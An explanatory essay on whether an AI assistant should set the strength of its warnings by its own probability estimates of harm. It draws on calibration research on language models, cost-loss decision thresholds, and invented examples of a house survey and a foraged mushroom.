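# Should an AI assistant with unreliable confidence estimates scale its warnings to them?

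## What an assistant decides when it warns someone

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models to answer questions and help with tasks. People also bring them plans, some of which will go badly. When an assistant notices a danger, it has to decide how strongly to warn the user. If it says too little, the user may suffer a loss that one sentence would have prevented, but saying too much may lead the user to drop a sound plan or stop listening to its warnings.

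The obvious guide to how strong a warning should be is the assistant's own estimate of how likely the harm is. Language models readily produce such estimates, but the estimates are often wrong, and researchers have measured some of the kinds of error. The assistant's designer therefore has to decide whether the strength of a warning should depend on an estimate known to be unreliable and, if so, how to adjust the estimate first.

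### Four steps of warning

Warning strength means how forcefully the assistant objects. Four levels are enough for most purposes. The right-hand column gives invented wording for a user who is about to buy a house without a structural survey.

| Step | What the assistant does | How it might sound |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Names the risk once, in passing | "Some buyers commission a structural survey at this stage." |
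| Caution | Names the risk and suggests a precaution | "Older houses can hide structural faults, so a survey is worth considering." |
| Clear warning | Puts the risk first and advises against the plan as it stands | "I would not buy this house without a survey." |
| Urgent objection | Tells the user to stop, and why, before saying anything else | "Please don't sign until a surveyor has seen it." |

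The ladder measures force and nothing else. On every step the assistant may still help with the plan, and the user still decides. The large developers agree on that much. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public statement of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, an assistant that sees a conversation running against the user's long-term goals should note the conflict "briefly and respectfully" and then accept what the user chooses. OpenAI illustrates this with a user who wants a resignation letter for the next day. The approved reply pauses before drafting and brings up the home the user has been saving for. Another user asks whether taking fentanyl twice a week is bad. Here OpenAI approves a plain account of the overdose risk and rejects a reply that opens by declining to endorse the habit. (The company updated the document on August 18, 2026, according to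 OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.)

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the corresponding document from Anthropic, takes a similar position. Claude may express concern about a legal but very dangerous activity, but should respect that the choice belongs to the person. The document counts excessive warnings as a failure. When human life is at risk, Claude should by default give basic safety information or point to emergency services, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. For deciding whether to help with something risky, the document lists considerations including the probability and severity of the harm and whether anyone can reverse it. It largely leaves Claude to judge how forceful a warning those considerations call for.

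Other fields have explicit rules for converting likelihood and severity into a warning level. The Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* bases the colour of a UK warning (yellow, amber or red) on the impact of the weather and the likelihood of that impact. A yellow warning can mean that moderate disruption is likely, or that something much worse is possible but far less certain, and readers have to open the warning to find out which. For American product labels, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) defines signal words that grade hazards. DANGER means that a hazard will cause death or serious injury unless people avoid it, WARNING means that it could, and CAUTION means that it could cause a minor or moderate injury. A lower likelihood can change a label from DANGER to WARNING, but never to CAUTION if the hazard could kill.

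### Two plans, with invented figures

Two examples will serve throughout. All their figures are invented.

A buyer has agreed a price for an older house and wants to save £600 by skipping the structural survey. Without the survey, a hidden defect would cost the buyer £20,000. A survey would reveal the defect in time for the buyer to renegotiate or withdraw and avoid the whole loss. Five in 100 houses of this age and type have such a defect. The assistant has seen the buyer's photographs, which show no cracks, and estimates a 2% probability that this house has one.

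A forager plans to eat a mushroom tonight, believing it is an edible species. Another species looks much the same, and a meal of it would kill. If the forager throws the mushroom away, they lose one meal. Of the mushrooms that foragers take for this edible species, 1 in 200 is the deadly one. The assistant, working from a photograph and a description, puts the probability that this mushroom is deadly at 1 in 1,000.

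Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, including whether the person could recover from it. The buyer could recover over some years. The base rate is how often the harm occurs across all cases of a given kind, which is 5% for the houses and 0.5% for the mushrooms. The stated probability is the number the assistant gives for how likely the harm is if the user goes ahead, which is 2% for the house and 0.1% for the mushrooms.

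Users will seldom see that last number, since OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them, but designers and researchers can ask for it. Some evaluations use a rating instead. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood of harm from AI advice on a scale from 1 to 7, with "Quit job without backup plan" as an example of a 6 and making a major decision with incomplete information as an example of a 4. Such a scale can rank plans by danger, but nobody can check a rating of 4 against events until someone assigns it a frequency.

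### Right order, wrong numbers

Checking a probability takes many cases. If an assistant gives a house a 2% chance of having a defect and the house turns out to have one, the estimate may still have been right, because 2% events do happen. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, since the assistant's replies are more like policies than individual choices. They are mostly concerned with users who have bad intentions, but the exercise works just as well for checking probabilities. If 1,000 buyers send the same description and the assistant tells each of them 2%, about 20 of the houses should have the defect, and if 50 do, the estimate was too low.

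Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, explains that a prediction of 10% risk is right if roughly 10% of patients given that prediction die. Ranking ability is how well the stated probabilities put riskier cases above safer ones, whether or not the numbers themselves are right. Medical statisticians call it discrimination, which *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* defines as the ability to rank-order patients correctly by outcome.

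Probability estimates can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. The invented table below lists the probability the assistant stated for each of ten houses and, in the next column, how many defects surveyors later found among 100 houses given the same probability.

| House | Stated probability | Observed frequency | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 8 |
| B | 15% | 3% | 12 |
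| C | 20% | 4% | 16 |
| D | 25% | 5% | 20 |
| E | 30% | 6% | 24 |
| F | 35% | 7% | 28 |
| G | 40% | 8% | 32 |
| H | 45% | 9% | 36 |
| I | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| J | 55% | 11% | 44 |

Every house with a higher number really is riskier, but every number is five times too large. Someone who can afford three surveys could still use the stated risks to choose houses H, I and J. Someone deciding whether to spend £600 on surveying house D could not, because its 5% risk would look like 25%. *Calibration*, a 2019 article on medical prediction, describes the same problem in algorithms with good discrimination whose risk estimates may be too high for all patients, including those who never fall ill. Researchers also check the numbers less often than the order. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which discrimination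 was reported for 63% of models and calibration for only 36%.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For warnings, it is the probability that a randomly chosen case that ended in harm had a higher number than a randomly chosen case that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and complete separation scores 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that inflates all its numbers by the same amount keeps its AUROC, because only the order counts. Luck in the outcomes also affects the score. The 1,000 houses behind the table are perfectly ordered but give an AUROC of only about 0.64, because even in row J, 89 out of 100 houses turn out sound.

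### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram shows calibration at a glance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) credits it to Murphy and Winkler in 1977. Researchers sort cases into bins by stated probability and plot one point per bin, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal.

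Suppose an assistant has judged 100 plans. It gave 50 plans a 10% probability of harm, and 10 of those (20%) caused harm. It gave 30 plans a 40% probability, and 12 (40%) caused harm. It gave 20 plans an 80% probability, and 10 (50%) caused harm. The 10% bin lies above the diagonal because harm occurred more often than the assistant predicted. The 40% bin lies on the diagonal, and the 80% bin lies well below it.

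Expected calibration error, or ECE, squeezes the diagram into one figure: the average gap between stated and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by the number of cases in it. For bins $b$ that hold $n_b$ of the $N$ cases, with stated probability $s_b$ and observed frequency $o_b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|o_b - s_b|.$$

In the example this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 30, or 11 percentage points. For the ten houses it is 26.

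The figure leaves out information that matters for warnings. It counts the size of each gap but not its direction, so 11 points could come from an assistant that is too calm, too alarmed or, as here, both. The weighting also gives rare cases little influence. If poisonous mushrooms and the like make up 1% of what users ask about, an error of 30 points on all of them adds only 0.3 points to the total. (For high-risk uses, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* also lists a maximum calibration error, which uses the worst bin instead of the average.) Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can also push its ECE towards zero by always predicting the overall average. An assistant that said 6.5% for all 1,000 houses would have an ECE of zero, but its estimates would not distinguish house A from house J.

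The ECE figure is itself somewhat uncertain, partly because it changes with the choice of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) starts from the known result that nobody can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. Its alternative compares cases with neighbouring predicted probabilities instead of using fixed bins.

### Overconfident about what?

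Most calibration studies of AI systems measure answer confidence, the assistant's stated probability that its own answer is right, rather than the probability of harm. A typical example is *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), in which the model answers a multiple-choice question and gives a confidence score out of 100. A correction function then adjusts the score towards the real probability that the answer is correct. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes answer confidence from the probability that a model generates a given response, which is easy to mistake for it and tends to be higher.

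Even a more capable assistant couldn't tell for certain from a description and some photographs whether a particular house hides a defect, whereas it might work out the answer to a multiple-choice question. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied this kind of uncertainty in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* by asking 17 language models for risk scores on outcomes in US Census data. The scores were highly predictive but widely miscalibrated, roughly as in the example of the ten houses.

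An assistant's confidence in its answer is related to the probability of harm, but how they are related depends on what the answer was. Suppose the assistant is 97% confident that the forager's mushroom is the edible species. The probability of death may be much lower than the remaining 3%, because most of that 3% may be for species that would only taste bad, with 0.1% for the deadly lookalike.

An overconfident assistant can warn too little or too much, depending on its verdict. Suppose an assistant judges plans "safe" or "dangerous", always states 90% confidence, and is right 75% of the time for each verdict. By the usual definition, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. When it answers "safe", it implies a 10% probability of harm, but harm follows in 25% of cases, so it warns too little. When it answers "dangerous", it implies a 90% probability of harm, but harm follows in 75% of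 cases, so it warns too much. Telling it to be less confident would strengthen its warnings about plans it had called safe and soften its warnings about plans it had called dangerous. A finding that a model is overconfident is therefore not, by itself, a reason to strengthen or weaken its warnings.

### The candidate rules

The rules on offer differ in what they do with the stated probability.

- The severity-only rule sets warning strength by how bad the harm would be and ignores the stated probability of the individual case.
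- The confidence-weighted rule sets it by severity together with the probability of harm in the individual case, for instance by warning only above a warning threshold, the probability at which a warning becomes worth its cost.
- A confidence-weighted rule can use a corrected probability, which replaces the stated number with the frequency that past cases with the same number turned out to have, so that house D's 25% becomes 5%.
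- It can instead apply a reliability discount, which moves the stated probability towards the base rate in proportion to how often the assistant's assessments are uninformative.
- A range rule works from the lowest and highest probability of harm that the calibration evidence leaves open, and adds a severity floor, a minimum warning strength for a class of severe harms that no low stated probability can reduce.

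## How assistants' stated confidence goes wrong

An unreliable number can still be useful, depending on what is wrong with it. In the ten-house example, every stated probability was five times too large, so a designer who knew that could divide each one by five and use the result. This is a stable distortion, meaning that the numbers still rank the cases correctly and the same correction works every time.

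A distortion can also vary with the subject or the difficulty of the case. Suppose an assistant's risk estimates are five times too high for houses and five times too low for mushrooms. Dividing every estimate by five would correct the ones for houses but make the mushrooms look 25 times safer than they are. The designer would need a separate correction for each subject, and enough past cases to calculate it. For a subject that nobody has checked, the designer can only say how far off the estimate might be.

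In the worst case, an assistant's stated probabilities carry no information. For example, it might say 5% for every older house, whatever the photographs show. Correcting the numbers can't add information the assistant missed, so the strength of a warning has to depend on the severity of the harm and the base rate.

Language models show all three faults, and one model may show different faults in different tests.

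### A usable order on the wrong scale

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to the ten-house example. The researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers set aside 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty. The model settled 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%, while its average stated probability was 61.7%.

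| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

In every row, the stated probability is far higher than the success rate, but the two rise together for stated probabilities up to 89%. The AUROC, which measures ranking ability, was 0.714. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to choose the 17 that the model rated at 75% or more. Those included 4 of the 9 successes, a success rate of 23.5%, compared with 7.1% for the rest.

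Correcting the stated probabilities is harder than ranking problems by them. Going by the table, 82.5% should be replaced with 37.5%, but that figure comes from three successes in eight attempts, and with one fewer success it would have been 25%. Some of the solved problems also share a line of proof, so the nine successes are fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence. The model listed only problems it rated at 50% or higher, so the study provides no evidence about low probabilities, which are what matter for most warnings.

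### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions: true-or-false trivia, science trivia, logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, reading comprehension, ready-made answers (about half of them false), and life expectancy. On average the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

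That 9-point gap hides errors in both directions. The models were overconfident when judging the ready-made answers and on the logic puzzles, where they got only 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

These question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and the model guesses the age at which they will die. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the real figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real figure was 92.0%.

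Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. People are overconfident on hard questions, and their overconfidence shrinks, and often turns into underconfidence, as the questions get easier. The models' confidence did rise as a wider margin made their guess more likely to be right, but it rose too little. Between the narrowest margin and the widest, it rose by 46 percentage points, while the real probability rose by 82.

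### Why noise is enough

Random error alone can produce the hard-easy effect. Suppose half of an assistant's questions are hard, with a 20% chance of a right answer, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. The assistant gives the matching figure as its confidence, but it misclassifies a quarter of the hard questions as easy and a quarter of the easy ones as hard. On hard questions it therefore says 20% three times out of four and 90% the fourth time, which averages 37.5%. On easy questions it averages 72.5%. It is overconfident by 17.5 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 17.5 points on the easy ones, yet across all the questions its average confidence and its accuracy are both 55%.

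The reason is that a mistake about a hard question can only push the number up, and a mistake about an easy one can only push it down. More generally, let $p$ be the real chance of a right answer on questions of a given difficulty, $m$ the average of $p$ over all questions, and $k$ the share of any change in $p$ that shows up in the stated confidence. If the overall average is right, then

$$\text{average stated confidence} - p = (1-k)(m-p).$$

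When $k$ is below 1, the gap is positive for questions harder than average and negative for easier ones. $k$ is 0.5 in the example and was about 0.56 between the two ends of LifeEval.

A designer sees the assistant's stated confidence but not the question's real difficulty, so it helps to sort the same answers by stated confidence. Of the answers marked 20%, 37.5% are right, because a quarter of them belong to easy questions. Among those marked 90%, 72.5% are right. Both stated numbers are too extreme, which is why the reliability discount pulls an unreliable estimate towards the base rate. If the assistant stated 37.5% and 72.5% instead, it would be perfectly calibrated, but it would still look overconfident on the hard questions because it could not always recognise them.

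A hard-easy effect does not prove bad calibration if the assistant could not tell how hard each question was. This objection does not apply to LifeEval, because the question states the margin. A model that fully used that information would have shown no gap between confidence and accuracy at any margin.

If the errors were only noise, average confidence would also match accuracy. It nearly did for the five reasoning models among the 11, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On LifeEval, their stated confidence averaged 53.5% and their accuracy was 54.2%. The other six, ordinary chat models, averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy, so they were overconfident overall, and their confidence also changed too little with difficulty.

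Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A slope of 0 means roughly that confidence fell as fast as the best achievable score, and a slope of 1 that it did not fall at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996. It stated about 80% confidence on average and hardly changed that figure for harder questions, so its confidence on this test was close to uninformative. DeepSeek-R1, at 0.05, lowered its confidence almost as fast as the best achievable score fell.

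### Are newer models better?

Most of the models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and some later ones have done better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

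The study uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who picks one of four options at random and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

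Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst by a wide margin, at 0.367, even though it was one of the more recent models. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 did better at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. Some of the progress may be in accuracy rather than calibration, because the Brier score rewards both. The random guesser who says 25% is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.1875.

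The comparison is cleaner in medicine because the averages are available separately. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, while its predecessor, GPT-4o, was overconfident by 12.5 points. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was almost certain of every answer but was right half the time.

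The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that choice as right. GPT-5 chose it 19% of the time. Its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, still far above its 19% accuracy. The test is a little unfair, because the questions did contain enough information and only the correct answer was missing from the options. A student might also pick the nearest remaining option, but should be less than 69% sure of it.

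Warnings that the details might be incomplete had almost no effect. The strongest warning was that the information might be insufficient and the models should answer cautiously if uncertain. With that warning, and with the correct options still in place, GPT-5's average confidence went from 80.9% to 79.8%.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested several 2026 flagship models. The paper is a small audit by an author at a technology company, and some of its conclusions depend on how the grading software marked the answers. In one part, models read values off charts and did simple reasoning with them. The table shows three of those results beside six from the medical study, three of which had the correct option in place and three of which had it removed.

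| Test | Model | Average stated confidence | Right | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |
| Charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 |
| Medicine | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 82.8% | −1.9 |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 90.9% | 78.4% | +12.5 |
| Medicine | Mistral-7B | 98.7% | 49.8% | +48.9 |
| Medicine, correct option removed | GPT-5 | 69.1% | 19.2% | +49.9 |
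| Medicine, correct option removed | GPT-4o | 86.3% | 38.2% | +48.1 |
| Medicine, correct option removed | Mistral-7B | 99.8% | 23.8% | +76.0 |

On charts, GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence is nearly always 98% and its answers are nearly always right. In the other part of the audit, the model had to find answers in a folder of invented financial documents. It was right about four times in five, but its stated confidence still averaged about 98%. A designer who had checked the model only on charts would have trusted that figure and overestimated its accuracy on the documents by nearly 20 points.

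These results show progress, but only for particular models on particular tasks. GPT-5's good record on complete medical questions did not hold when one option was removed. People who ask for advice about a plan often leave out something important without knowing it, so the questions with a missing option may be a better guide to how an assistant would do when advising them.

### Guessing rates are not calibration

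The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a figure for the models of autumn 2026 that readers can easily mistake for a measure of calibration. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test, which originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and lets a model decline to answer. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), reports a "hallucination rate". This is how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, calculated as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partly right or declined.

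The rates vary enormously. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The firm's October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. (The firm removed some of the easier questions in October, so the step from 51% to 59% may not mean that OpenAI's models got worse.)

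Measuring a guessing rate doesn't require the model to state a probability, and a model with a worse guessing rate can be better calibrated. For example, two hypothetical models each get 80 of 100 questions right. The first answers every question, gets 20 wrong and states 80% confidence each time. Its guessing rate is 100%, but its calibration is perfect. The second declines 18 questions, gets 2 wrong and states 60% confidence in each of its 82 answers. Its guessing rate is 10%, but 98% of its answers are right, so it is underconfident by 38 points.

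An assistant that seldom admits ignorance about facts may also be quick to give a verdict on a plan it cannot judge. But even if an assistant readily admits ignorance, that would not show that events it gives a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time.

### What the number measures

Two studies from 2026 suggest that an assistant's stated confidence partly measures something other than how likely its answer is to be right.

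Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question with an answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. The same answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. When the models gave a percentage, they rated the answer 18 points higher on average if it appeared to be their own. When they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points.

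The bias ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 for the larger Qwen3 (both using percentages). GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, had a bias of 11 points with percentages and 22 with words. An assistant trained to agree with its users would instead have given the user's answer the higher rating.

The researchers also asked about each of the four options in turn. Only one can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. For answers in the model's own turn, the ratings added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. Attributing the answers to the user lowered the totals to between 135% and 243%. This is an easy improvement, but the totals are still much too high.

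Part of the problem comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each model before and after that training, using the probabilities it assigns internally to each option. Expected calibration error rose by 13 points on average, and the chat format added nearly 3 more.

The bias matters for warnings when an assistant gives a verdict before a probability. If the assistant has told a buyer that a house looks sound, it may well give a lower estimate of the chance that this verdict is wrong than if the buyer had offered the verdict. Asking for the probability first, or in a separate conversation, may be better, although the study tested neither and dealt only with factual questions.

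*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what a model's stated confidence predicts. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and had to either pass it on to a user or reply "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it stated its confidence.

Across eight models, stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the stated percentages separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the models' internal probabilities for the answer options.

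Stated confidence seems to include a readiness to commit that has little to do with evidence. If a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will predict that choice very well and the truth less well, even if it is purely an estimate of whether the answer is correct. To test whether this explained the gap, Kumaran took the four non-reasoning models and removed from their stated confidence whatever it shared with their internal probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether a model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

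Reasoning models showed the same gap, but their stated confidence was better than their internal probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in four of the seven available comparisons. By contrast, Gemma 4 31B stated 100% confidence on more than 98% of the questions in one test, so its stated confidence gave almost no information about which answers were right.

If estimates of harm work the same way, using them to set the strength of a warning is somewhat circular. The estimate would partly reflect how ready the assistant already was to object, and the designer would be treating that readiness as evidence about the house or the mushroom. Kumaran's experiments do not settle this, because they concern answers, not harms.

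### From answers to harms

A confidence-weighted rule depends on the probability that a user's plan will cause harm. None of these studies measured that probability, so their results apply only partly to such a rule.

Models can probably rank cases well even when their confidence numbers are poorly calibrated, including on questions like a house purchase. This pattern appeared in the conjecture study, where the model forecast an event, and in the census study by Cruz and colleagues, where models estimated risks for real people. Both tasks are closer to judging a house purchase than answering trivia is. But each study ranked cases within a single domain, so a model that can tell a riskier house from a safer one may still be unable to compare the risk of a house with that of a mushroom.

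The corrections almost certainly do not carry over, if only because the numbers are in a different range. A random guess on a four-option multiple-choice test is right 25% of the time, and the models in these studies were usually right more than half the time, whereas the buyer's risk is a few per cent and the forager's is a fraction of one per cent. Models also tend to round. In LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' numbers and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of five. Rounding to the nearest 5% would turn both the buyer's 2% and the forager's 0.1% into zero. That error would be small in a calibration study, but it would leave the forager without a warning.

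Even the direction of the error is uncertain. On the hardest LifeEval questions, models gave their guesses a 34% chance of being right, but only 10% were. Perhaps the models adjust their estimates too little in response to evidence, so that small chances come out too large. In that case an assistant would tend to overstate rare harms and warn about them too strongly. But the models may instead trust their own judgement too much. If an assistant with that fault decided that the forager's mushroom was edible, it would be too sure of it, and its 1 in 1,000 estimate of the risk would be too low. LifeEval cannot separate the two explanations, because every probability in it is about the model's own success.

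## Setting warning strength by the probability of harm

The case for the confidence-weighted rule is a short argument.

1. A warning should be as strong as the expected harm it averts warrants. (Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.)
2. The assistant's stated probability is the best available estimate of how likely the harm is.
3. So the assistant should set the strength of its warning by the severity of the harm and the stated probability together.

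Most people would accept the first premise, with a qualification discussed below. The faults in models' confidence estimates count against the second. But a wrong estimate does not always lead to a wrong warning, so how accurate the estimate must be depends on how the assistant uses it.

### The warning threshold

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. Meteorologists use it to work out what a forecast is worth. In the model, someone can either pay a cost $C$ for a precaution or risk a loss $L$.

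| | Harm would occur | Harm would not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | $C$ | $C$ |
| Go without it | $L$ | 0 |

The precaution costs $C$ whatever happens. If the probability of harm is $p$, going without it costs $pL$ on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when $pL > C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The warning threshold is the cost of the survey divided by the loss it prevents, which is £600 / £20,000, or 3%. The assistant's estimate for the buyer's house is 2%, which is below the threshold, but the base rate of 5% is above it. Whether the assistant should warn the buyer therefore depends on which of the two numbers is more reliable.

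The forager's decision is less sensitive to errors in the estimate. Suppose the meal is worth £10 and, for the sake of argument, losing a life counts as a £1 million loss. The threshold is then 1 in 100,000. The assistant's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times higher, so the decision would be the same even if the estimate were far too high or several times too low.

Thresholds in practice also tend to be low. Richardson lists estimates of 3% for drying raisins outdoors, 2% to 5% for orchard owners, 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. A designer therefore needs to know whether an assistant can distinguish a 2% chance of harm from a 6% chance.

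In the formula, $L$ must be the loss that the precaution prevents, so if a survey would save the buyer only half the £20,000, the threshold doubles to 6%. $L$ also depends on the user's circumstances. A buyer who plans to demolish the house has no use for a survey, whatever the probability of harm, and an assistant that doesn't know about the demolition will get the threshold wrong even if its probability estimate is accurate.

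The model also includes only average losses, so the first premise needs qualifying. Average losses are a reasonable guide for an insurer with thousands of houses, but most people buy one house at a time. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, worked through an example with a hazard that strikes on one day in 30 and a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. The average loss was lowest when the forecasting system gave false alarms on about 8% of the days without the hazard. Minimising the worst monthly totals required false alarms on about 23% of those days. A buyer who would be ruined by a £20,000 repair has a similar reason to want a warning even when the probability of needing that repair is below 3%.

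### Four strengths instead of two

To choose among four levels of warning, the assistant needs to know what each one costs if the house is sound and if it is not. The figures in the table below are invented. They assume that stronger wording persuades more buyers to order a survey, but that a clear warning or an urgent objection also drives some buyers away from sound houses or makes them stop listening. These side effects cost an average of £180 per buyer for a clear warning and £720 for an urgent objection.

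| Step | Buyers who order a survey | Average loss, sound house | Average loss, defective house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | 10% | £60 | £18,060 |
| Caution | 50% | £300 | £10,300 |
| Clear warning | 80% | £660 | £4,660 |
| Urgent objection | 90% | £1,260 | £3,260 |

Given the probability of a defect, the assistant multiplies the figures in the last two columns by the chances of a sound and a defective house respectively, adds the results and picks the step with the lowest total. At 2%, a mention costs £420 on average and a caution £500, so a mention is enough. At 5%, a caution has the lowest average cost, £800, compared with £960 for a mention and £860 for a clear warning.

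Giving a caution instead of a mention costs an extra £240 per buyer and prevents £8,000 of loss for each defective house, so it is worthwhile when the probability of a defect is above 3%. By the same calculation, a clear warning is worthwhile above 6% and an urgent objection only above 30%. For the forager, though, an urgent objection is easily worthwhile. If it persuades one forager in ten who would have ignored a clear warning, it saves an average of £100 per forager when the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000, and overreacting wastes a meal at most.

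The figures are made up, but any designer who uses several warning strengths is assuming something like them. Writing out the table lets other people see and challenge those assumptions.

### What a wrong number costs

Suppose the assistant estimates a 2% chance of a defect for each house in a group, but 6% turn out to be defective. It stays silent, and buyers lose an average of £1,200 each, which a £600 survey would have prevented. The error costs £600 per house. Now suppose it estimates 5% for houses of which only 1% are defective. It warns, and buyers each pay £600 to avoid an average loss of £200, which wastes £400 per house.

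In general, if the true frequency is $q$ and the threshold is $t = C/L$, a number on the wrong side of the threshold costs

$$L\,|q - t|$$

per case. A number on the right side costs nothing, however wrong it is. An assistant that said 40% for the houses with a 6% defect rate would be out by 34 points instead of 4, and every buyer would get the right advice. (This is for a plain choice between warning and silence. On the four-step ladder there are three thresholds to cross, but each mistake costs less, because even a mention leads some buyers to order a survey. The £600 error shrinks to £240 and the £400 error to £160.)

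A constant bias in the stated probabilities shifts the effective warning threshold by the same amount in the opposite direction. If every stated probability is 2 points too high, an assistant with a 3% threshold starts warning at a true risk of 1%, and if every one is 2 points too low, it starts at 5%. A designer who knows the bias can cancel it by adjusting the nominal threshold. In the ten-house example, where every stated probability was five times too large, the effective threshold was 0.6%.

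Those ten houses also show that the average calibration error is a poor guide to how much money buyers lose. The error was large, at 26 points. But the true risks ran from 2% to 11%, so nearly all the buyers should have had a survey anyway, and with the inflated estimates they all got one. Only the buyers of house A, with a true risk of 2%, paid for a survey that wasn't worth it. That cost them £200 each, or £20 per buyer averaged over all ten houses. The assistant that said 2% when the true risk was 6% had a calibration error of only 4 points, but it cost its buyers 30 times as much.

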